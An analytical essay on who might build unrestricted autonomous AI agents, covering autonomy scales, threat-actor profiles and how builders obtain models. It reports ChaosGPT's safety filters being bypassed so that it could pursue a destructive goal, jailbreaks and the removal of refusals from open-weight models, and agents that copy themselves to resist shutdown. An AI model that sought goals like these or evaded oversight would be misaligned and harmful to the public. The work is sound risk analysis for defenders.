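# Who would build unrestricted autonomous AI agents, and why

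## What an unrestricted autonomous agent is, and why its builders matter

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions (running code, browsing the web, sending messages, making payments) and reacting to the results. An unrestricted autonomous agent acts without a human approving its steps and without working limits on the goals or actions it will accept. Some AI developers decline to build such agents, or release agents only with limits and monitoring. How much that restraint achieves depends on who else would build unrestricted agents, what they could obtain, and why they would want to.

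### From a model to an agent

Every current AI agent contains a model, usually a large language model, which is a program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. The model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Some developers keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights themselves and offer access through their own service, where they can monitor customers and cut them off. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they can't monitor the downloaded copies or take them back.

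A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University, describes scaffolding as usually quite simple. The scaffold translates the model's text into commands for a program such as a web browser, then feeds the outcome back to the model as the next prompt.

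Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the loop with an expenses claim. A user asks the agent to file the receipts from a business trip. The model plans to transcribe each photo, extract the amount and vendor, choose a category, and submit the claim through the company's system. The scaffold carries out a step and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. If the system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, a fixed script would stop. The agent can detect that it lacks information about the cap and ask the user for permission to open the expense policy on the shared drive. If the user agrees, it can read the policy, revise the plan, and continue.

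Safeguards can sit at several points in that loop. Training can make the model refuse some requests, and the scaffold can hold back any claim over a hundred dollars until the user confirms it. The user can withhold a tool. If the model is closed, its developer can also filter requests and ban accounts. When someone downloads an open-weight model to run on a private machine, only the trained refusals come with it, and the new owner can change the weights that produce them.

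Agents were poor at all this until recently. When participants in the 2024 workshop asked one to reserve a library book, it reserved the wrong one at the wrong branch. By April 2026, agents had written a 100,000-line compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) with very little human guidance, according to *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

### Three meanings of "unrestricted"

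People call an agent "unrestricted" when no human approves its steps, when it does not refuse harmful goals, or when nobody can switch it off. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can work for hours without a person approving each step, but an automated check is still meant to block destructive or irreversible actions. By default, it used to ask the user before each command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, which suggests that many had stopped reading them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for most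 individual and team plans. These are the company's own figures, and the testers worked in a mock environment with none of their own code at risk, so real users may be more careful.

Users who let an agent act without approving each step can still supervise it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5%.

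A system that refuses nothing may have no autonomy. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how researchers in 2022 took a model built to design medicines and turned it towards toxicity. Within six hours it had produced 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents, but it took no action in the world, and a person would have had to do everything after that. Toner and colleagues judge how "agentic" a system is by the complexity of its goals and environment, its independent planning and its direct action. A chatbot that will tell a hacker anything also scores low on direct action, because nothing happens until the hacker acts on the advice.

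An agent that nobody can switch off may have a dull purpose. Qu and colleagues describe "self-sovereign" agents, which pay for their own operation and keep running without people, and four levels of progress towards them. At Level 1, a human sponsor supplies the accounts and computing power, and the agent is easy to stop. A Level 2 agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a single host, which can shut it down. At Level 3, it copies itself to new hosts faster than anyone takes the copies down, and at Level 4 it also changes its methods as platforms change their defences.

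Hardware offers another route. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on blockchain networks that run inside sealed processors and generate their own keys, so that even the person who deployed one cannot inspect it or act in its place. According to the paper, people deploy these agents to earn money. In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) studied Spore.fun, a live experiment of this sort whose agents hold their own crypto wallets and social media accounts. An essay on the site Hyperdimensional explains that self-sovereign and rogue are related ideas, but that an agent can be self-sovereign without being rogue.

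It is unclear how close the higher levels are. Qu and colleagues found little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and cited a 2025 test in which leading agents completed about 2.5% of freelance projects. That figure predates the current models, so it is more useful as a baseline than as an upper limit on what agents can do.

ChaosGPT, from 2023, had two of the three properties, since nobody approved its steps and it had no working limits. Its anonymous maker got around the safety filters of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and told the resulting agent to "destroy humanity". According to Hendrycks and colleagues, it got no further than compiling research on nuclear weapons and posting tweets. It lacked the third property, because closing the program would have ended it. In the rest of this assessment, an "unrestricted" agent is one with the first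 two properties. Lacking an off switch makes such an agent more dangerous, and a builder may leave one out on purpose or by accident.

### Placing a system on a scale

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) divide autonomy into five levels, from no stars to four, based on how much the model determines what a program does. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The last column applies each level to the expenses claim.

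| Stars | What the model determines | Name | Who is in control | In the expenses claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the program's course | Simple processor | Human | Summarizes a receipt |
| 1 | Which of several paths the program takes | Router | Human decides how things happen, system decides when | Sends the receipt to "travel" or "meals" |
| 2 | Which tool to call, with what inputs | Tool call | Human decides what happens, system decides how | Fills in the right form |
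| 3 | What to do next and whether to continue | Multi-step agent | Human decides what functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how | Works through the whole claim |
| 4 | What new code to write and run | Fully autonomous agent | System | Writes its own program to deal with an unfamiliar claims system |

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk rises with each step because people hand over more control. Up to three stars, the developer decides what code the agent can reach and can, for example, block all communication with outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause breaches its developer did not foresee. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to weigh against this risk. They acknowledge the opposing view that fully autonomous systems could teach us about human intelligence or help correct human error, but reply that even a very general AI should leave people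 with some control.

The scale is a little dated. By the table's test, an ordinary coding agent of 2026 earns four stars even when a human approves every command. The paper's text is stricter. It defines full autonomy as writing and executing code "beyond predefined constraints", and Claude Code with its automated check doesn't clearly meet that definition. Other scales define the top level differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades systems by the user's role, from operator to observer, and even the observer keeps an emergency off switch. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. An assessor who reads "fully autonomous" in a product announcement or a threat report therefore needs to check which scale is being used. The stars are a decent guide to how much the software does by itself, but they don't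 measure whether it would accept a harmful goal or whether anyone could stop it.

### Why one developer's restraint may not be enough

It matters who builds AI agents because careful developers may hold back, or even solve the technical problem of making agents safe, and someone else may still build a dangerous one. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a 2023 essay by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gave an early and explicit statement of this argument in three steps.

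Bengio reasons that machines can in principle match human intelligence because brains are biological machines, and that computers would then pull ahead because they can copy themselves, pool what the copies learn and read far more than any person. Developers already know how to train systems to pursue goals, and such a system is potentially rogue if its goals don't reliably include human well-being. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that they do, so a dangerous version becomes possible as soon as the principles of superhuman AI are known, without the extra discovery that a safe version needs.

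Building an unrestricted agent becomes accessible to more people, whereas building a nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise. People can download software, hardware gets cheaper, and anyone who can write a sentence can give a language model a goal. Bengio's *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, also from 2023, adds that a safe system with no goals of its own would not solve the problem, because a simple wrapper could turn it into an agent, as the hobbyist project Auto-GPT had just done with ChatGPT.

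After that, one willing builder is enough. Bengio's most extreme example is a person who wants mass death. He argues that seeing the danger won't stop everyone from building such an agent, because people can be greedy, malicious or badly mistaken, and some knowingly take enormous risks. He cites the physicists who went ahead with the first atomic test in 1945 despite some uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. He also argues that an agent could be hard to shut down, because software is easy to copy and people who depend on its services may resist switching it off.

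The third step is partly arithmetic. If 1,000 people could build such an agent, and each independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If only one person could, it would be 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and real builders influence one another, but the calculation supports Bengio's claim that restricting access by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the overall risk by almost as much. People disagree about whether a single builder would be enough once defenders also have capable agents.

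The FAQ also invites readers to put their own probabilities on the argument. Let $P_A$ be the chance that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI. Given that, $P_B$ is the chance that someone deliberately gives it a catastrophic goal, and $P_C$ the chance that someone instructs it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. $P_D$ is the chance that existing defences protect us. The risk is then roughly

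$$P_A \times \left[1-(1-P_B)(1-P_C)\right] \times (1-P_D)$$

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the two kinds of builder appears. If the chance is 10% for builders who intend a catastrophe and 50% for those who don't, the combined chance is 55%, so in that case considering only the first kind would miss most of the danger. Bengio's examples of the second kind are armed forces that want agents for cyberwar and companies competing for market share. Both may find that more autonomy makes a system more powerful, and the harm then comes from an intermediate goal that nobody asked for. The distinction matters because good evidence that an agent is dangerous might stop a company but would, if anything, encourage someone who wants to cause harm.

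Bengio was writing about superhuman systems, which he said did not yet exist. His reasoning about access and willing builders also applies to weaker agents, though they can do less harm.

Hendrycks and colleagues add a group missing from Bengio's division, people who would release an agent on purpose without necessarily wanting anyone hurt. Besides those who want to cause harm, they list people who want AI development to go as fast as possible, people who regard AI as humanity's rightful successor, and people who grow attached to chatbots and come to demand freedom for them. They argue that releasing a capable agent could be enough to cause mass destruction, even if nobody told it to do damage. They also observe that when many groups can act alone, the least risk-averse of them may decide the outcome for everyone. They mostly catalogue motives. For instance, they note that sociopaths and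 psychopaths make up around 3 percent of the population, but that figure is very weak evidence of how many people are both willing and able to build an agent.

### "Cautious" compared with whom

A cautious lab is a developer that withholds, limits or monitors agents because of their risks, though the label is always relative. Anthropic is an example. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. It had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet Amodei called stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks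 authoritarian states must not build it first, so worry about other builders is also a cautious lab's reason to keep building. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported mounting criticism of the company from AI safety advocates it once counted as its closest allies.

What counts as restraint also changes over time. In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, for fear of emptied bank accounts. About a year later, Qu and colleagues listed payment frameworks, including one from Google, that could let software pay with no human involved. Builders are therefore best compared with a particular developer making a particular decision at a given date. The assessment should cover everyone less restrained than that developer, which can include a rival lab that also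 calls itself careful.

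## What to record about each kind of builder

After choosing a cautious developer and a date for the comparison, an assessor still has to describe everyone less restrained than that developer. An actor profile describes one kind of builder by its means, motive and deterrability. Means covers the builders' abilities and resources. Motive covers why they want an agent and how they regard the harm it could cause. Deterrability is how far the prospect of punishment, loss or failure would stop them from building one.

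AI companies already describe the people they worry about, but often too vaguely for anyone to check. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies. Some policies use labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and some describe nobody. An exception is the policy of Magic, a startup, which describes a talented computer science undergraduate who works for three months and uses $1 million worth of computing. Zhang worries that two companies can appear to measure the same risk while having quite different attackers in mind.

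### Means

Zhang breaks means into six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing service | Runs its own copy of a model | Builds tools and workflows around a model | Changes the weights | Makes breakthroughs |
| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Knows the concepts, can follow a protocol | Some specific expertise, can plan | Carries out and fixes work unaided | Intuitive mastery |
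| Organizational capacity | One person, or up to four who share all the work | About 4–12 people, informal leader | 12–30 people with defined roles | 30–100 people under central command | 100 or more, with institutional memory |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Restricted or institutional access | Its own purpose-built facilities | Large facilities, kept up over time | (none) |
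| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | $1,000–$50,000 | $50,000–$1 million | $1–10 million | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under a day | A day to a week | A week to a month | 1–6 months | Over 6 months |

He designed the scheme for developers deciding whether to release model weights, with weapons and hacking in mind, but it transfers to agent builders fairly easily. Technical sophistication needs the most adapting. At tier 1, people depend on a model hosted by a company and so face its safeguards. At tier 2 they can run an open-weight model themselves, at tier 3 they can write a scaffold, and at tier 4 they can alter the weights that produce refusals. Building an unrestricted agent from scratch therefore takes roughly tier 3 or 4. Someone who downloads a finished scaffold and a model someone else has altered may need only tier 2, so a profile has to record what people can obtain as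 well as what they could make.

Prior domain knowledge is the builder's own expertise in the field where the agent will act. It largely determines how much difference the AI makes. An expert may want only a fast assistant, while a novice needs the AI for steps an expert would find routine.

Infrastructure means what a builder already has, and it is easy to confuse with money, which the builder could use to add to it. Zhang separates access to infrastructure from control of it, because a university can withdraw a laboratory pass but nobody can withdraw equipment that the builder owns. Money matters for agents because a builder can spend it on letting the agent work for longer. Zhang cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when the testers allowed them more computation. An evaluation run on a small budget may therefore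 understate what a well-funded builder would get from the same model.

The thresholds for money and time come from past attacks. Nearly all of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo cost about $69 million. For time, Zhang used 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates. A quarter of the plotters took 20 days or less to prepare, and a quarter took more than 285. For hacking, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before anyone detected them (a median of 14 days in 2025) rather than preparation time. He treats both time measures as rough proxies, and he calls the top money tier preliminary because so few cases reach it. I expect the thresholds to work less well for builders who aren't planning attacks.

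One of Zhang's completed profiles describes a radicalized researcher with graduate training in microbiology who works alone, can use a shared university laboratory, has little money and has pursued the plan for several months. Zhang codes the profile, in the order of the table, as 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, with high scores for patience and knowledge and low ones for money and organization. A quiz on biological facts would reveal little because the researcher already knows the biology, so Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, using participants who have real expertise. His other example, a five-person criminal group, has more money and technical skill but knows less about its targets, so for that group he recommends testing what the model can teach. A label such as "moderately capable" would fit both profiles without showing that they call for different tests.

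Zhang's fluency tiers don't quite match his descriptions. He writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond consumer interfaces, which is tier 1 by his own definitions, but he codes the researcher as tier 2. He calls the criminal group's fluency "intermediate" but codes it as tier 3. A difference of one tier can matter a good deal, because it determines whether the researcher depends on a hosted service. It helps to record the observation behind each tier and to give a range where the evidence is thin, which Zhang's scheme allows.

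The research organization RAND uses a single scale instead. Nevo and colleagues created it in 2024 for a report on protecting model weights from theft. The scale has five classes, each described by the largest operation it would include.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing in place |
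| 2. Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
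| 5. Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades |

Each class includes all the capacities of the classes below it. That makes the scale quick to use and convenient for setting security requirements, and RAND kept it for a second report in July 2026, on protecting research ideas (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). But the scale doesn't suit builders who are strong in some capacities and weak in others. Zhang's researcher has a class 1 budget, a class 3 timescale and the laboratory access of an insider. RAND has to make an exception for insiders. They have far less money and expertise than a crime syndicate, but RAND puts both in class 3 because defending against them takes a comparable investment.

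RAND's classes also describe operations, whereas Zhang's tiers describe actors. An untargeted attack belongs in class 1 or 2 even if a capable hacking group sends it out. Similarly, a large organization may build an agent as a side project with two people and a small budget. An assessor should therefore ask what resources a builder would commit to the particular agent, which are often much less than the builder has.

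### Motive

Zhang's scheme deliberately leaves out motive. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a paper on secret tampering with AI models, include it in their table of threat actors, along with capability, constraints, access and the consequences of getting caught. Considering motive changes their list of suspects. They rule out cybercriminals as leading candidates, mainly because tampering pays less than ransomware or data theft. An assessor who looked only at means might well have ranked them near the top.

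Banerjee and Aarne's motivation column lists reasons such as ideology, personal grievance and competition between states. A profile of agent builders also needs to record their attitude to the harm. They may want it, accept a risk of it, or not see it, and criminal law draws roughly the same lines between intention, recklessness and negligence. Bengio divides builders into those who intend a catastrophe and those who don't, which groups the reckless with the unaware. A profile should separate these two because they respond differently to evidence of danger. A builder who hadn't seen a risk may stop on learning about it, but one who accepts the risk has already decided that it is worth taking or that other people will bear the harm. That builder will stop only if the risk turns out to be larger than they thought or starts to fall on them.

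A builder's attitude can differ from one harm to another, so the profile should name the harm each attitude applies to. An extortionist who releases an agent on a company's network wants the ransom, probably accepts that a hospital's systems might go down in the process, and may never have considered that the agent could keep running after the job is over. "Malicious" accurately describes the extortionist's attitude to taking the ransom but is misleading about the risk that the agent keeps running.

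Outsiders can't easily tell whether a builder has accepted the danger or hasn't seen it. A builder's response to a clear warning is some evidence, since someone who adds limits or withdraws the agent probably hadn't seen the problem. Carrying on is more ambiguous, as some builders who do so have weighed the danger and accepted it, while others have heard the argument and think it is wrong. I would record disbelief separately from recklessness where possible, because a good demonstration could still change a disbeliever's mind.

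Risk formulas can miss builders who don't realize they are creating something harmful. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Guru, Moix and Klein, who work at Anthropic, give the example of an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an attack program that can spread by itself. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a user with no hostile intent scores zero however dangerous the program is. Guru and colleagues add the components of their score instead. As a result, the total indicates only how much attention a case deserves and no longer estimates whether an attack will succeed.

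### Deterrability

The economist Gary Becker supplied the usual starting point for thinking about deterrence. In Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a person offends if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Offenders differ from other people in their costs and benefits, on this view, and need not differ in their basic motivation. If people care only about average outcomes, punishment deters an act when

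$$p \times C > G$$

where $p$ is the probability of punishment, $C$ is its cost to the builder, and $G$ is the gain from building compared with the next best option.

A builder might expect to gain $50,000 from an unrestricted agent and consider the punishment as bad as losing $200,000. If the chance of punishment is 10%, the expected cost is $20,000, so building is still worth it to them. They give up once the chance passes 25%, or 20% if the authorities also confiscate the $50,000.

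In this formula a lawmaker can get the same deterrence from tripling the punishment as from tripling the chance of it. Research on crime suggests otherwise. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, a review of that research, concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters more than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment in particular:

- In a randomized trial, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue fines.
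- Under California's "three strikes" law, people who faced a very long sentence for their next serious offence had arrest rates about 20% lower than a comparable group, but the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the avoided crime was worth.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent deterrent effect.
- In Florida, offending did not fall detectably when people turned 18 and began to face adult courts.
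- A national survey found that young men expected a higher risk of jail for car theft once they reached adulthood, but it found no convincing change in their behaviour.

Nagin thinks the first months of a likely punishment provide most of the deterrence and that adding years to an already long sentence deters little more. He also points to the informal consequences of arrest, such as losing a job or the respect of friends, which begin with the arrest and may be worse than the sentence. Even a certain punishment must be unpleasant to deter people, though it can be mild. It is less clear how much the speed of punishment matters. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks it second, after certainty and ahead of severity, but Nagin considers its effect ambiguous even in theory, since some people would rather get a prison sentence over with.

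None of these studies involved people building AI agents, so they are evidence by analogy. The analogy seems reasonable for individuals who have something to lose, and it is not very reassuring. If only one in a thousand people who run an illegal agent on a private machine gets caught, then even a punishment equivalent to $10 million has an expected cost of $10,000. Builders act on their own estimate of the probability of getting caught, which may differ a lot from the true one. Banerjee and Aarne's column on consequences lists items such as criminal prosecution and diplomatic costs but doesn't estimate how likely they are. Nagin's evidence suggests that this likelihood matters more than the severity of the consequences.

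Fines and lawsuits have another weakness. In 1986 the legal economist Steven Shavell analysed what he called the judgment-proof problem, in which people who cannot pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing $10 million of damage, the expected damage is $100,000, so a $20,000 precaution that removes the risk is worth taking. A company that would have to pay in full will take it. A builder whose total assets are $500,000 will skip it, because it can lose no more than that and its expected loss is only $5,000. The standard remedies are compulsory insurance and rules that apply before any harm happens. The problem also affects rich companies, because a large enough catastrophe would do more damage than any company could pay for.

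Fines, prison and damages work by threatening punishment afterwards. Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. If the builder's chance of success is $s$, the condition for deterrence becomes $p \times C > s \times G$. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of punishment didn't deter the builder, but it would if the chance of success fell below 40%. RAND's security levels rely on denial. A level 3 system can probably thwart class 3 syndicates and insiders, whatever they think of the law.

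Denial can work on people who have no money, expect to stay anonymous or don't mind dying. Even if it doesn't discourage them, it may still stop them. It can also stop builders who don't see the harm in what they're doing. Threats have little effect on these builders because they don't think they are doing anything that deserves punishment. But denial usually has to be in place before a model's weights are public.

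Zhang's graduate researcher shows what a complete profile looks like. He supplies the means. The other entries follow from his description, with less confidence.

| Part | Radicalized graduate researcher |
|---|---|
| Means | Zhang's code 2, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4, though the text supports tier 1 for technical sophistication. Strong on knowledge and patience, weak on money and organization |
| Motive | Ideological; wants the harm |
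| Deterrability by punishment | Probably low. Has a career to lose, but has kept to the plan for months |
| Deterrability by denial | Higher. Depends on a laboratory that the university can close to them and, if tier 1 is right, on an AI service that can ban them |

### Where sorting goes wrong

A real builder can fit more than one profile. Banerjee and Aarne note that insiders and states overlap when an intelligence service recruits a company's employee. Criminals also overlap with legitimate security researchers. One extortionist in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) claimed that two of the companies they extorted had paid them official rewards for reporting security flaws. When a case fits two profiles, an assessor should generally assume the builder has the means of the better-equipped one. For example, an employee working for a foreign intelligence service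 may have a personal grievance and a state's money.

A researcher at a cautious lab can also resign and take years of knowledge to a less careful employer or to their own project. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even a class 1 attacker could plausibly obtain a company's research ideas through former employees. A profile therefore needs a date, and an assessor should revisit it after events such as layoffs or a new funding round.

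Skill has become a less reliable sign that a user is dangerous, and polish a less reliable sign that a state is behind an operation, though assessors have often relied on both. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's actions to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of users who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second.

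Technical skill was a weak guide to who scored highest. With skill removed from the score, to avoid comparing it with itself, its correlation with the remainder was only 0.28, or about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques a person used was no better a guide, and whether they worked through a chatbot or a coding agent made no clear difference. Scores were higher among people who used the model for hands-on work inside a victim's network. The 54 users who had AI help in moving from one compromised machine to another averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The highest scorer, a suspected state group, used about as many techniques as each of dozens of medium-risk users, but differed in having a scaffold that let the model carry out most of the operation by itself.

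Anthropic's September report, which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, concludes that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. A politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking individuals and a state spy each sustained campaigns against many victims that would have required a skilled team a year earlier. Anyone can now download public scaffolds that provide much of the same automation.

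As a rough illustration, suppose that states are behind one intrusion in ten, and that a state's intrusion is 20 times as likely as anyone else's to look highly sophisticated. A sophisticated intrusion then has a 69% chance of being a state's work. If AI reduces that factor from 20 to 2, the chance falls to 18%. An investigator who still uses the old factor will blame states for many intrusions by individuals, and so assume the wrong motive and the wrong kind of deterrence. It is safer to base each part of the profile on its own evidence, for example by inferring motive from the choice of targets.

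The two Anthropic sources support somewhat different conclusions. Anthropic describes the September cases as its most notable ones, not as typical misuse. They show that one person can now run operations of this kind, but not how many people do. The 832 accounts are a larger group but also a selected one, since Guru and colleagues kept only cases with enough detail to classify. Selection would also make skill and danger look less related among the banned accounts than they are among attackers in general if Anthropic noticed some users because they were skilled and others because their requests were alarming. Better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. The rise is also a change in the mix of cases, so it can't show by itself that there are more attackers.

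The sample of banned accounts leaves out anyone who avoided detection, and those people are unlikely to resemble the ones who were caught. RAND warned in a 2024 report that most of the advanced groups it discusses operate for years before discovery, so an analysis based on detected operations will systematically underestimate them. People who run open-weight models on their own machines never appear in a company's customer records. Neither do people who thought about building something and gave up, so a list of banned accounts can't be used to measure how well deterrence works. Because Anthropic banned these users for malicious hacking, the sample contains hardly any of the hobbyists, companies and enthusiasts who might build an unrestricted agent without breaking a rule.

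## What a builder can get hold of, and how soon

A builder can use anything other people have already made that they can get access to. Someone who could never train a capable model, for example, may still be able to rent one, download one, or run one on a stranger's account. The six main routes differ in price and in who can interrupt the builder later.

| Route | Main cost | Who can interrupt it | Whom it admits |
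|---|---|---|---|
| Rent a closed model | Usage fees | The model's developer | Almost anyone, for uses the safeguards allow |
| Use stolen access | Little; the victim pays | The developer and the account's owner | People who can steal or buy credentials |
| Download open weights | Hardware, or a hosting company's fees | The host, or nobody if the hardware is private | Individuals for small models, funded groups for the largest |
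| Train an open model further | Computing time and expertise | Same as for downloading | Skilled individuals for small changes, AI companies for large gains |
| Distil a closed model | Millions of queries, then training | The developer, while the copying lasts | Mostly AI companies and states |
| Train from scratch | Tens of millions of dollars and up | Chip suppliers and governments | Large companies and states |

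### Renting and stealing access

Renting gives a builder access to the strongest models on the market, but with the developer's safeguards in place. Claude Opus 4.7 refused hacking tasks so consistently that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, couldn't finish its benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Safeguards on other closed models are easier to bypass. The nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers can patch a closed model, though, so a builder who relies on a jailbreak may suddenly lose the agent, which matters far more if it is meant to run for months than for an afternoon. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before using the models most capable of hacking,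 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

With stolen access, someone else pays and the account is in someone else's name. Anthropic describes extortionists who took a company's API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the account holder's expense. One key kept working for about three weeks, and the thieves used it to attack other organizations. The model was still running on Anthropic's machines, so the model's refusals and Anthropic's monitoring still applied. A stolen key is therefore most useful to a builder who has no money or whom the developer has already banned. Stealing the model's weights would also remove those limits, but it is much harder.

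### Downloading and adapting open weights

Once a builder has downloaded the weights, the developer can do nothing more, so developers of open models have tried to reduce the danger beforehand. Z.ai, a Chinese company, warned in August 2026 that its new model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The controls don't seem to have achieved much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them with simple techniques between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI had already found that the previous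 version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks it was given.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to limit what Kimi K3.1 Pro knew by cutting hacking data before releasing the model's weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This approach is sturdier than refusal training because removing a model's refusals can't recover a skill it never learned, though further training could still teach it.

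Size is the main obstacle to running the best open models privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte each, they fill the memory of about 38 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. In April 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has 8 trillion parameters. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he roughly estimated that running a model of that size would take around 100 H100s and cost around $10,000 a day.

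Smaller models need much less hardware. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters. If each parameter is compressed to half a byte, the model fits into 160 gigabytes, the memory of two H100s. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models of the day within a year. A hobbyist may therefore get a given ability some months after a funded group does.

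Many builders won't need to own any hardware, because hosting companies run open-weight models and charge by use. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 this way for hacking experiments, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. A customer banned by one host can run the same weights on another.

Further training can greatly improve a model whose weights are already public. According to Z.ai's model page for *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from additional training. Announced only two months after GLM-5.2's release, it more than doubled its predecessor's results on benchmarks of exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack). Z.ai writes that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training grew, although Axios reports that the company also had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A hobbyist couldn't expect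 to repeat what a major developer like Z.ai did, but removing refusals is a far smaller change, which one skilled person can make and share.

### Copying a closed model

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, records the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers often include the steps of a solution, which makes them better training material than most text on the internet. The developer avoids much of the cost of discovering how to produce such answers, but still needs a decent model to start from and the computing power to train it.

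In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude in this way. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The average was under 700 exchanges per account, so many of the accounts might have looked like those of ordinary customers. Anthropic's September report again lists distillation among its seven areas of misuse, and one distillation case was the only misuse it describes that involved the company's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes.

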